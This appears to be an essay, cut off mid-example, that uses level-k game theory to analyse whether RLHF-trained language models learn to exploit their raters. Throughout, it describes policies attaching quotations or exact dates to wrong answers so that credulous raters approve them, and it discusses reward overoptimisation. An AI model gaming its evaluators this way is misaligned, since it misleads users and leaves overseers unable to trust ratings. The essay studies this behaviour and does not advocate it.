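# AI policies that reason one level above their human evaluators

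## How ratings train a language model and how levels of reasoning are counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. AI companies use it to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The raters work fast and often know too little about the subject to check the answers properly, so they can end up approving wrong ones. Level-k theory comes from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games of strategy. It sorts players by how many steps of "what will the others do?" they work through before they choose. In these terms, the trained model might be described as a player that thinks one step further than its raters. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* why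 such a gap would matter: a player with more strategic depth can exploit one with less.

### From ratings to a policy

The policy is the language model, treated as a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over answers. RLHF changes that distribution in three steps.

First, the policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the best one. Developers also collect scores and right-or-wrong verdicts. Comparisons are popular because people often find it easier to compare two attempts than to grade one (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022, *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*).

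Second, the developer trains a reward model to stand in for the raters, who are far too slow to judge every answer that training requires. The reward model is another neural network. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual recipe turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

When the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when A leads by one point and 95 percent when A leads by three. The developer adjusts the network until its predictions fit the raters' actual choices.

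Third, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards the answers that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policy is trained to maximise the average of r minus β times a measure of the distance between its distribution and the starting model's. When β is small, the policy can move far from the starting model if doing so raises its score.

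The preference formula, known in physics as a Boltzmann distribution, assumes that raters are noisy but unbiased. Such a rater sometimes picks the worse answer, more often when the two are close, but doesn't consistently favour any kind of bad answer. Lindner and El-Assady argue that this is false of people, and that researchers keep the assumption mainly because it makes learning tractable. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. The assumption matters because more ratings average out noise but not bias. If raters favour long answers whatever the content, another hundred thousand ratings will only fix that bias more firmly in the reward model. This kind of mismatch between the assumed rater and the real one is called misspecification.

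### Three rewards

Suppose a rater has three minutes to check an answer about a long article. The answer is wrong, but it includes a quotation that seems to support it, and the rater approves. In this case, the true reward, which is whether the answer is correct, differs from the human reward, which is whether the rater approves it. The training reward is the automatic score that the algorithm uses, which in RLHF normally comes from the reward model.

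True and human reward part because a rater can't see correctness directly. She sees cues, visible features of an answer that she takes as signs of correctness, and the less time she has the more she leans on them. Common shortcuts are:

- trusting length, detail and neat formatting
- trusting a fluent, confident tone
- accepting quotations, references and figures without looking them up
- preferring an answer that agrees with what she already believes
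- checking the easiest part and assuming the rest is as good

These cues are reasonable to use, because a writer who knows the subject will often be more detailed and more confident, and will find a quotation more easily. They become unreliable when something other than knowledge of the subject produces them.

Human reward and training reward diverge for more mechanical reasons. The reward model was trained on a limited number of judgements, from raters who disagree with one another, about answers from an earlier version of the policy. As training continues, the policy produces answers unlike those, and the reward model has to extrapolate. It will score some of them too high, and the algorithm steers the policy towards those answers.

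More data and a bigger reward model can narrow the gap between human and training reward, but not the gap between true and human reward, because a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. One useful measure of those mistakes is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator approves. The evaluator may be a rater, a reward model or another AI system.

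### Guessing two thirds of the average

John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest, so everyone has to guess what everyone else will guess. Nagel (1995) turned this idea into an experiment in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each person in a classroom group of 15 to 18 wrote down a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won 20 Deutschmarks, about $13.

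Players who don't think about the others at all might write anything, and their guesses will average 50. That is level 0. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of it, about 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to have got that far and guesses 22. Level 3 gives 15, and the series runs down towards zero, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the one set of guesses from which nobody gains by departing alone. In the notation that Zhang and Sarkar use, the rule is

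a(k) = BR(a(k−1))

where a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR is the best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given a belief about what the others will do. For the guessing game this works out as a(k) = 50 × (2/3)^k. (Strictly, a player's own guess also moves the average, so in a group of sixteen the level-1 guess is nearer 32.6 than 33.3.) From level 1 upwards the players are rational in the sense that they do the best they can given their beliefs. Only the beliefs are off.

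The average first guess in Nagel's two-thirds sessions was 36.73, and nobody chose zero. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22. In all the versions of the game she ran, only 6 to 10 percent of guesses corresponded to three or more steps of reasoning. Given the other guesses, the best choice was about 25, which is roughly a level-2 guess. Players did best by reasoning slightly further than the others, and a player who reasoned all the way to the equilibrium of zero would have lost.

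The same groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. The median guess in the two-thirds sessions fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. Nagel found no support for the idea that people had learned to think more deeply. The most common guess stayed at two steps from the previous round's average throughout. A much simpler rule explained the changes better: people who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and people who had aimed too low aimed higher. On average, 73 percent of the adjustments in a session fitted this rule. Behaviour can therefore drift towards the equilibrium under feedback without anyone reasoning further than before, and the same may be true of a policy trained over many rounds of reward.

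### Mixed beliefs and noisy choices

Plain level-k has an awkward feature. A level-3 player believes that everybody else is at level 2, when the room plainly contains people at level 1 and below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced that belief with a mixture. Their players know the relative numbers of all the levels below their own, and overlook the possibility that anyone thinks as hard as they do. The levels themselves follow a Poisson distribution,

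f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where f(k) is the share of players at level k and τ is the average level. A level-k player's belief about the share at a lower level h is f(h) divided by the sum of f over levels 0 to k−1. The Poisson form encodes a guess about effort: each extra step means doing all the earlier steps plus one, so the ratio of level-k to level-(k−1) players shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player thinks 40 percent of the other players are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. She expects their average guess to be 40 and guesses 26.7.

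| Level | Guess, plain level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |

More thinking brings a player's beliefs closer to the truth in the cognitive hierarchy, but can move them further from it in plain level-k. Despite this apparent advantage of the hierarchy, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in their survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, knew of no experiment that had cleanly separated the two models by people's choices. Records of which payoffs people looked up before choosing favoured plain level-k.

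Real players also slip. Quantal response softens the best response, so that better actions are merely more likely:

P(s) = exp(λu(s)) / Σ exp(λu(s′))

Here u(s) is the expected payoff of action s, the sum runs over all available actions, and λ measures precision. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows her choices approach an exact best response. If two actions differ by one unit of payoff, she chooses the better one 73 percent of the time at λ = 1, 95 percent at λ = 3 and almost always at λ = 10. With two options this is the same formula the reward model uses, so standard RLHF already treats its raters as quantal responders. Some modellers use a cruder error term. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives each level a fixed chance of missing the best response, which makes a ruinous mistake as likely as a harmless one. Quantal response seems the better default for raters,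 since they probably waver most when the options are close.

Economists also use softened choice without levels, in a model called quantal response equilibrium. Its players have correct beliefs about how the others choose, including the noise in those choices, unlike players in a level-k model.

### How deep people go

Most estimates put people between one and two steps, with a few at three. Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 sets of guessing-game data and got a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61 (the paper's introduction and table labels swap the two). For 60 games of other kinds, they got a median of 1.55, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as a working figure for new games.

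Classifying individuals is harder than fitting an average. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, had people play a series of small matrix games and rejected the idea that players correctly anticipate what others will do. The number of people at each level is less certain. According to Crawford and colleagues, Stahl and Wilson classified 18 of the 40 people in their 1994 experiment as level 2 and 8 as level 1. The 1995 analysis, of a similar experiment, added a "worldly" type that responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players, and it classified 17 people as worldly and only one as level 2. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits the data, and they may well be right, but the difference shows that the counts depend heavily on which types the analysis includes.

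The clearest evidence about individuals in their survey comes from Costa-Gomes and Crawford, who had 88 people play 16 different two-person guessing games without feedback. In these games, each type's predicted guesses were far from the others'. Forty-three people made guesses that matched one type's almost exactly in at least seven games: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, 3 at level 3 and 8 who played the equilibrium.

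Depth of reasoning varies across people, games and stakes. Camerer and colleagues' estimates for separate groups playing the guessing game range from zero to 4.9, with chief executives at 1.0 and game theorists at 3.7. In one version of the game, estimated depth roughly doubled when the stakes rose from $1 to $4. Crawford and colleagues report an experiment in which a person's level in one game was only weakly related to their level in another. Judging an answer by its cues is much more like a signalling game, where one player must infer what the other knows from what the other does, than like guessing numbers. The most relevant estimate for rating may therefore be one that Camerer and colleagues mention in passing from unpublished data, which put average depth in signalling games below one.

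Researchers disagree about why people stop so early. Camerer and colleagues point to the limits of working memory. Crawford and colleagues think the main reason is that people don't expect others to go further, though they grant that the evidence is inconclusive. If a rater stops at one step because she assumes the writer is sincere, a warning might get her to go further, but it won't help if she has run out of working memory. Players sometimes reasoned more deeply after experimenters asked them to state what they expected of others, which slightly favours the second explanation.

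An action does not always reveal the level of reasoning behind it. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two players who each claim part of a pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If the pool is ten coins and a level-0 player claims six, level 1 claims the remaining four, and level 2 responds by claiming six. A claim of six could therefore come from either level 0 or level 2. To test language models, Zhang and Sarkar build games in which every level up to a chosen depth has its own action. Ordinary question answering does not guarantee a distinct action for each level, and a correct, well-sourced answer looks the same whatever level of reasoning produced it.

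### Numbering writers and raters

Applied to ratings, the count alternates between the two sides.

- The level-0 writer ignores the rater and answers sincerely. Quotations and confidence appear when the writer has grounds for them.
- The level-1 rater responds to that writer, and so trusts the cues.
- The level-2 policy responds to the trusting rater by producing the cues whether or not the answer is right.
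- The level-3 rater expects this and discounts them.

As an invented example, suppose that half of all answers are right, and that sincere writers attach a quotation to 80 percent of their right answers and 20 percent of their wrong ones. If a level-1 rater approves every answer with a quotation, 80 percent of her approvals are correct and her false positive rate is 20 percent. A level-2 policy attaches a quotation to every answer, which raises her false positive rate to 100 percent even though she judges exactly as before. A level-3 rater gives the quotation no weight and has to find another way to check answers. Greater precision, in the quantal sense, doesn't help the level-1 rater, because it only makes her approve answers with quotations more reliably. Whether RLHF actually produces a level-2 writer is a separate question from how the levels are counted.

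This numbering has a precedent in the economics of lying. A survey by Crawford and colleagues describes Crawford's 2003 model, in which a player sends a message to an opponent before a game of pure conflict. Level 0 in that model means a truthful sender and a credulous receiver. Here, the credulous receiver is level 1 instead, because believing the message is the best response to a truthful sender. The survey also covers experimental evidence of credulity from a study by Wang and colleagues, in which most senders exaggerated in their own favour and most receivers still gave the messages more weight than they deserved.

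The higher levels are all defined from level 0, and level 0 is an assumption of the modeller. Camerer and colleagues call their version, uniformly random choice, a placeholder. Crawford and colleagues stress that hardly anyone in the experiments plays at level 0, which mainly describes what level-1 players assume about others. In one experiment that recorded team-mates' chats as they played the guessing game, more than half started from some such assumption, usually random choice, but not all from the same one. Modellers also change level 0 to suit the game. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program for matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. Its level-0 player expects the opponent to repeat the last move. The program estimated each person's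 shifting level from round to round, with softened choices, and beat 27 of 30 volunteers. This is good evidence that the model predicts play, but weaker evidence that people think in levels, because an earlier machine by D. W. Hagelbarger won more than half its rounds (5,218 of 9,795) just by looking for patterns in people's play.

Random choice would make no sense as level 0 for ratings, because random text contains no cues for a rater to trust. A sincere writer is a reasonable substitute, but other choices are possible. If level 0 is a salesman instead, the level-1 rater becomes a sceptic who marks down polished writing, and the level-2 writer learns to sound plain. A policy counts as level 2 only relative to the sincere writer at level 0.

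## The view that training puts a policy one level above its raters

On this view, a trained policy is level 2 because it is a best response to a level-1 rater. Raters count as level 1 because they read cues roughly as if the writer had no interest in pleasing them, and training searches for the answers that win the most approval from raters who read that way. The basic version of the view doesn't require the policy to think about its raters.

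### Training as a search for the best response

Write A₁(x, y) for the probability that a level-1 rater approves answer y to prompt x. A level-2 writer is the policy π with the highest average approval from that rater:

π₂ = argmax E[A₁(x, y)]

The average is over the prompts and the policy's answers. RLHF has the same objective, apart from the penalty for moving away from the starting model, provided the reward model reproduces the raters' verdicts. A player in an experiment finds her best response by imagining what her opponent will do, while training finds it by trying answers and making the ones that scored well more likely. Level-k theory classifies players by what they choose, so it puts both at the same level.

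The order of events in RLHF strengthens the argument. By the time the policy starts training, the reward model is fixed and reflects how raters judged earlier answers, so it can't adapt when the policy finds a new trick. Raters who would have noticed the trick can't respond until the developer asks them for fresh ratings. The policy therefore gets a huge number of tries against an opponent whose strategy is fixed, whereas a player in most games has to guess what the other side will do.

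Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built a similar game with a second language model in the rater's place. A sender model wrote messages in support of a contested claim, and a receiver model then chose a stance on it. The sender's reward was how far the stance moved toward the claim, and the receiver's parameters stayed fixed. Reinforcement learning made a small sender, with 3 billion parameters, about as persuasive as large models, and the gains carried over to receivers of other designs. This is decent evidence for the view about training. It is little evidence about human raters, although 45 people who reviewed 149 exchanges found the receiver's changes of stance reasonable on the whole.

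### A rater who trusts quotations

Suppose a policy knows the answer to 60 percent of the questions it gets. Before training, it attaches a quotation to 80 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, that gives:

| | With a quotation | Without a quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 12 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 |

A level-1 rater who is used to this writer believes that an answer is right with probability 48/60 (80 percent) if it has a quotation and 12/40 (30 percent) if it doesn't. If she wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible and only has time to check for a quotation, she approves the answers that have one and rejects the rest. She judges 76 of the 100 answers correctly and approves 12 of the 40 wrong ones, a false positive rate of 30 percent.

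The policy now adds a quotation to every answer. Some of the new quotations may be genuine but irrelevant, and others may be invented, but the rater doesn't look them up and approves all 100 answers. Human reward rises from 60 to 100 percent, while true reward stays at 60 percent. Her false positive rate is now 100 percent, and her accuracy has fallen from 76 to 60 percent. Because she approves every answer, her ratings no longer reward correct answers more than wrong ones.

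The rater's rule was the best one available for the answers she based it on. Her only mistake is to assume that the writer hasn't changed, and in a sense that assumption is built into the reward model, which the developer froze before the writer changed.

The penalty on distance from the starting model slows all this down. Suppose an approval is worth one point. If q₀ is the starting chance of a quotation, the chance after full training is

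q = q₀e^(1/β) / (q₀e^(1/β) + 1 − q₀)

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, the share of wrong answers that carry a quotation, which is also the rater's false positive rate, rises from 30 percent to 54 percent. It reaches 76 percent with β at 0.5 and 98 percent with β at 0.2. A developer who sets a large β gets a policy somewhere between level 0 and level 2. The same setting also holds back whatever useful changes the ratings would have produced.

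### Why one step ahead pays best

A level-2 policy wins as much approval from a level-1 rater as any policy can, and a higher-level policy can win less. This is easiest to see in a laboratory game that Wang, Spezio and Camerer ran and that *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) describes in detail. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and sends the receiver a message, also from 1 to 5. The receiver then picks an action from 1 to 5, and does best by matching the true number. In one version, the sender does best if the action is one higher than the true number.

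Suppose the true number is 2, so the sender wants an action of 3. Crawford numbers the levels differently, but the table uses the same numbering as for writers and raters.

| Message | Action of a trusting receiver (level 1) | Action of a receiver who subtracts one (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (level 0, honest) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 (level 2) | 3 | 2 |
| 4 (level 4) | 4 | 3 |

A message of 3 gets a trusting receiver to take the action the sender wants. A message of 4 works on a receiver who subtracts one, but a trusting receiver takes it literally and overshoots the target by one, which is as far off as an honest message would have left the sender. Similarly, in Nagel's guessing games, the best choice took only slightly deeper reasoning than the average one.

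The quotation example has to be extended before a third level changes anything. A level-3 rater gives the quotation no weight and relies on the base rate. Since 60 percent of answers are right, her best option is to approve every answer, so she does no better than a rater who is fooled by the quotation.

The rater needs another way to find out whether an answer is right. Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to her, and she can establish the truth about any answer by checking it, but each check subtracts 0.35. A level-1 rater wouldn't check. She expects to be right 80 percent of the time about answers with a quotation and 70 percent of the time about the rest, so a check would gain her only 0.2 or 0.3. The level-3 rater expects to be right only 60 percent of the time without checking, so a check gains her 0.4. She therefore checks every answer and approves only the right ones.

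A level-4 policy responds to this checking rater and gains nothing from extra quotations, so the penalty pulls it back to the starting model's habits, which are those of the sincere writer. Level-1 raters would approve 60 percent of its answers, compared with 100 percent of the level-2 policy's.

This view describes how a policy acts, and a policy may be able to reason more deeply than its behaviour suggests. A policy capable of ten levels of reasoning would still act like a level-2 player if it knew that its raters were at level 1.

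Policies may also stop gaining depth once more depth brings no net benefit. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models a population in which more sophisticated players can sometimes deceive less sophisticated ones, but each extra level carries a penalty. For rock-paper-scissors, the paper constructs a stable mixture of levels in which deeper players win more but their larger penalties cancel the gain. The parallel with RLHF is loose, since nobody knows what penalty an extra level would carry for a language model. Still, as long as raters stay at level 1, their approval gives a policy no reason to act as though they reasoned more deeply.

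### Raters who differ

Real rating pools mix people who trust cues with people who check answers. Suppose the reward model learns the average verdict of such a pool. A quotation doesn't change the verdicts of the checkers, who approve right answers and reject wrong ones, but it still wins over the other raters. Always adding one therefore remains the best response as long as any raters are trusting. But the gain from adding one shrinks as the share of trusting raters falls, and the penalty starts to matter. With β at 0.2, the policy adds a quotation to 98 percent of its wrong answers if every rater is trusting, 84 percent if half are, and 41 percent if only one in ten is.

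This would reverse only if some raters counted quotations against an answer. Suppose 70 percent of raters approve only answers with a quotation, and 30 percent, tired of padding, approve only answers without one. Always quoting then wins 70 percent approval, never quoting wins 30 percent, and the sincere writer gets 54 percent. The policy therefore learns to always quote, and would switch to never quoting if the raters who dislike quotations became the majority.

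This resembles a result in Crawford (2003), *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, which starts from the Allies' feint at Calais before the Normandy landings. In its game of pure conflict, players who reason to equilibrium would ignore each other's messages. The model includes both level-k players and fully sophisticated players who know how common each kind is. According to Crawford's lecture, when sophisticated players are rare, sophisticated senders choose the message that fools the most common kind of lower-level receiver. Sophisticated receivers can also be deceived. When sophisticated players are common on both sides, messages do not affect the outcome.

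A policy that could tell raters apart would do better than one that sides with the majority. If specialists' prompts read differently from novices' prompts, it could use quotations for one group and plain writing for the other. Training against varied raters might also make a policy more persuasive in general. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, turned historical trials at London's Old Bailey into games in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a court. They trained small models as persuaders against simulated courts that weighed evidence in different ways, some by Bayes' rule and others with known human biases. These models changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than models trained only against the Bayesian courts, even when the audience was a different model, GPT-5-mini. The courts were all language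 models and differed in how they updated their beliefs, not in reasoning level, so the result applies only tentatively to human raters. It is still some evidence that a more varied pool of raters is not a safeguard in itself.

### How far people discount a motivated sender

So far we have assumed that the rater reasons at level 1. The best support for this assumption comes from experiments in which people receive messages from someone with a reason to mislead them.

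In the game with numbers from 1 to 5, Wang, Spezio and Camerer varied the gap between what the two players wanted. When there was no gap, senders told the truth and receivers believed them, as theory predicts. With a gap of one, senders exaggerated in the direction that would benefit them if receivers believed them. With a gap of two, messages still carried information and receivers still followed them, although in the only equilibrium receivers ignore the message and always choose 3. According to Crawford, receivers' actions in both versions were higher than the true number and higher than the best response to senders' actual behavior. The second comparison is the relevant one for raters because it shows that receivers trusted these particular senders too much.

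Cai and Wang (2006) had already tested the same theory in a laboratory experiment, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*. Receivers relied on messages more than the most informative equilibrium allows, but senders were also more truthful than it allows, and average payoffs for both sides were very close to the equilibrium prediction. A good part of the receivers' trust was therefore deserved. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication in Taiwan and could sort their participants into levels.

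People might send honest messages because they dislike lying, which would weaken the comparison with a policy that may not share the dislike. In *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) ran an experiment to separate this explanation from strategic thinking. They found that the vast majority of truthful messages in the strategic setting were also best responses to what the sender believed. This suggests that people are honest mostly when they expect to benefit from it. A policy with better information about its receivers and no dislike of lying would presumably exaggerate more, and receivers used to human senders would overtrust it more than they overtrust people.

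People also miss what they could infer from another person's willingness to act. Crawford describes a betting game by Brocas and colleagues. In one situation, a player gets 10 if she declines a bet and either 25 or 5 if she accepts, with equal chances as far as she knows. She should decline, even though 25 and 5 average 15, because her opponent would get nothing in the state where she gets 25, knows when that state has occurred, and will decline. The bet can therefore only go ahead when she gets 5. Similar reasoning shows that no player should bet, but half the participants did. A rater who takes a quotation at face value makes much the same mistake, because she doesn't ask why the writer included it.

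Omissions are as hard to interpret as exaggerations. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders had private information that they could reveal or withhold. They revealed good news and withheld bad news. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. This is quite close to what we would expect on the level-2 view, where one side correctly anticipates the other's credulity. Raters also lack such feedback when nobody tells them whether the answers they approved turned out to be right.

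Film studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which provides a test outside the laboratory. If audiences were fully rational, studios would rarely benefit from doing this. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios withhold every film below 50 from critics. Viewers should then expect a withheld film to be a 25, so a studio with a 40 would do better to show it to critics. If studios then withhold only films below 25, viewers should expect a 12.5, and so on, until studios withhold only the very worst films. A viewer who does none of this reasoning assumes a withheld film is average, a 50.

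*To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) found that, among 1,303 widely released films, hiding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 percent higher domestic box-office revenue. The follow-up, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), reports that fans rated hidden films about half a point lower, out of ten, than comparable films that critics had seen, as one would expect if some of the audience had been too hopeful. The revenue difference was smaller abroad, especially in Mexico, where films usually opened after the American reviews had come out.

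This doesn't prove that hiding a film raises its revenue. Studios chose which films to hide and never hid a really good one, so the hidden films may have had some other advantage. Brown and colleagues tested whether that advantage was an unusually good trailer, but hidden films with heavy marketing earned less than expected, which doesn't fit that explanation. Their equilibrium model wrongly predicted that hidden films would earn less, by 10.1 percent in 2000–2005 and 7.5 percent in 2006–2009. They actually earned 5.9 and 30.1 percent more. A cognitive hierarchy model predicted gains of 10.5 and 17.7 percent. The films are fair evidence that audiences discount too little, but the estimates of how many steps of reasoning viewers take are close to useless. The estimate for the earlier period is 1.64 steps with a standard error of 9.93, and for the later period it is zero.

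The studios seem to have overestimated their audience. An early draft of *To Review or Not to Review?* quotes a film executive who reasoned that showing critics a bad film can only put people off. Yet in 2000–2005 studios hid only about 6 percent of films from critics, as if viewers reasoned almost perfectly, and probably lost money as a result. The share rose to about 18 percent in 2006–2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios learned from their results faster than audiences did, partly because new young viewers keep arriving, but they call this speculation. If they are right, a sender who gets regular feedback gradually gets one step ahead of receivers who get little. A policy in training gets a score for every answer it writes, which is far more feedback than a studio gets from a few releases a year.

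Receivers in these laboratory experiments generally know what the sender stands to gain, and still trust too much. A rater may not know that training has shaped the answers to win her approval, which should make her easier to mislead. But a rater with enough time can look up a quotation, while most of the laboratory receivers had only the message to judge by. In practice, raters' credulity probably depends more on their time and expertise than on how many levels they could reason through if asked.

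### What the view predicts

No published study appears to have fitted a level-k model to the ratings that developers use in RLHF. The view combines research on people who receive messages from motivated senders with research on language models trained against a fixed judge. Each body of research supports one half of the argument. Connecting the halves is an inference, but it leads to predictions specific enough to be proved false.

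If this view is right, approval should rise faster than correctness during training, and the false positive rate should rise with it. Experiments on misled raters test this directly by comparing people's mistakes before and after RLHF. A general improvement in presentation could also raise approval, so it is more informative to check where the new cues appear. In the quotation example, the share of answers with quotations rises by 20 percentage points among right answers and by 70 among wrong ones, because fewer wrong answers had quotations before training. A cue that used to separate right answers from wrong ones should stop doing so. Features that raters ignore should change much less, even if they are equally good signs of correctness.

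The direction of change should also depend on the raters. If a developer trained one copy of a policy on ratings from people who reward quotations and another on ratings from people who distrust them, the first should quote more and the second less. Each should get more approval from its own kind of rater than from the other. A policy trained on trusting raters shouldn't show signs of double bluff, such as a deliberately plain style meant to win over a sceptic, because that would lower its approval. If it did show them, plain level-k would be the wrong description.

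These behavioural predictions would hold whether the policy worked out how its raters think or merely kept the habits that scored well. In a stronger version of the view, the policy has some model of the rater's reasoning and responds to that. This leads to a further prediction that can be tested without retraining. If the policy is told that its reader looks up every quotation, it should stop using quotations to make its wrong answers convincing, even if no rater in training ever checked one.

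## The view that a policy fits raters' errors without reasoning about raters

A policy could change in every way the level-2 view predicts without containing any representation of a rater. According to the rival view, we should normally expect this, because training strengthens whatever habits score well, and when raters make systematic mistakes, some of those habits will exploit the mistakes.

### One training update

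Suppose a prompt asks when the Forth Bridge in Scotland opened. The correct answer is 4 March 1890. The policy writes four answers and a reward model scores them, having learned to favor detailed answers because raters trust them more.

| Answer | Correct? | Score | Score minus average | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 1890 | Yes | 1.8 | +0.7 | More likely |
| 12 May 1887 | No | 1.6 | +0.5 | More likely |
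| 1890 | Yes | 0.8 | −0.3 | Less likely |
| 1887 | No | 0.2 | −0.9 | Less likely |

The algorithm then changes the network's weights, θ, by

Δθ = η Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where Aᵢ is the score of answer yᵢ minus the average score, η is the step size, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that answer more likely. In this case a wrong answer with an exact date gains, while a right answer without one loses. The same weights produce the policy's answers to other questions, so exact dates will probably become more common there too.

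This is the core of the GRPO algorithm, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in full. The complete version also divides by the spread of the scores, limits how far one batch can move an answer's probability, and penalises distance from the starting model. An older algorithm, PPO, trains an extra copy of the model to predict an unfinished answer's final score. GRPO omits this predictor, which is the closest either algorithm comes to a model of the evaluator.

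The rater affects this calculation only through four numbers, so the update works the same way regardless of what she believes or why she trusts exact dates. It favours any behaviour that goes along with a high score, and a habit of giving exact dates is presumably easier to learn than a theory of how the rater thinks.

This view is right that training doesn't require a policy to reason about raters, but the policy might do so anyway. An RLHF update strengthens whatever computation produced the high-scoring answer, including any prediction of how the rater would react. Language models have material for such predictions before RLHF begins, because they were pretrained on a great deal of text about examiners, customers and gullible readers.

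### What "one level above" can mean

When someone says that a policy is one level above its raters, they could mean any of these:

- Its answers are the ones that a best responder to those raters would give.
- The network contains a model of how the raters judge, and this model affects its answers.
- The network reasons about the raters while it answers, working from what they will believe to what it should write.

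A policy needs some model of its raters to reason about them, but that model can affect an answer without any step-by-step reasoning. A policy with a poor model of its raters may also reason about them at length and still miss the best response.

Three policies that don't know when the bridge opened could all answer "12 May 1887" for different reasons. The first has a habit of giving the day and month. The second has an internal estimate of how convincing a text will look to its reader, and favours text that looks convincing. The third reasons that the reader has no time to check and will take an exact date as a sign of research, so it supplies one. All three get the same score, so the reward doesn't favour any of them over the others. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make a similar point about graders, the automated processes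 that score a model's outputs. A model can consistently earn high reward without representing its grader, and they call it reward-seeking only if it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Going by their answers alone, all three policies are at level 2. Researchers who study nested beliefs instead define a player's level as the depth of its beliefs about other players' beliefs, as in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024). A player at the lowest level is "subintentional", meaning that it treats the other side's actions as part of the environment. The policy with the date habit is at this level. It is one level above its raters by its outputs but below them by its beliefs, so both sides of this dispute can describe it accurately.

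### Errors that people don't share

The policy trains against the reward model, and some of the reward model's errors don't come from the raters. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens (fragments of text) because the reward model scores them highly. A rater would presumably reject such text, so a best responder to raters wouldn't write it. In these cases the policy isn't level 2 relative to its raters, even judged only by its outputs, though it may still be a best response to the reward model.

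Overoptimisation is the general name for this problem, in which the training reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the experiment used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. As optimisation against a proxy continued, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept climbing.

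The gold score followed a similar path when no policy was trained at all. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The gold score then fitted the curve

R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and a and b are constants for each proxy. The gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Picking the top-scoring answer takes no thought about who did the scoring, so overoptimisation is not in itself a sign that a policy models its evaluator.

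Gao and colleagues also found that the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. If exploiting an evaluator depended on understanding it, we might expect the larger policy to exploit it more. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only two sizes of a model that is now very old. Gao and colleagues describe their models as too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warn that the pattern may break down once models can do so.

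A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps show why quality can rise before it falls. A policy has three possible answers, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and starts by giving them 49, 49 and 2 percent of the time. The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the worst answer and 0 for the other two, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Full training with penalty weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

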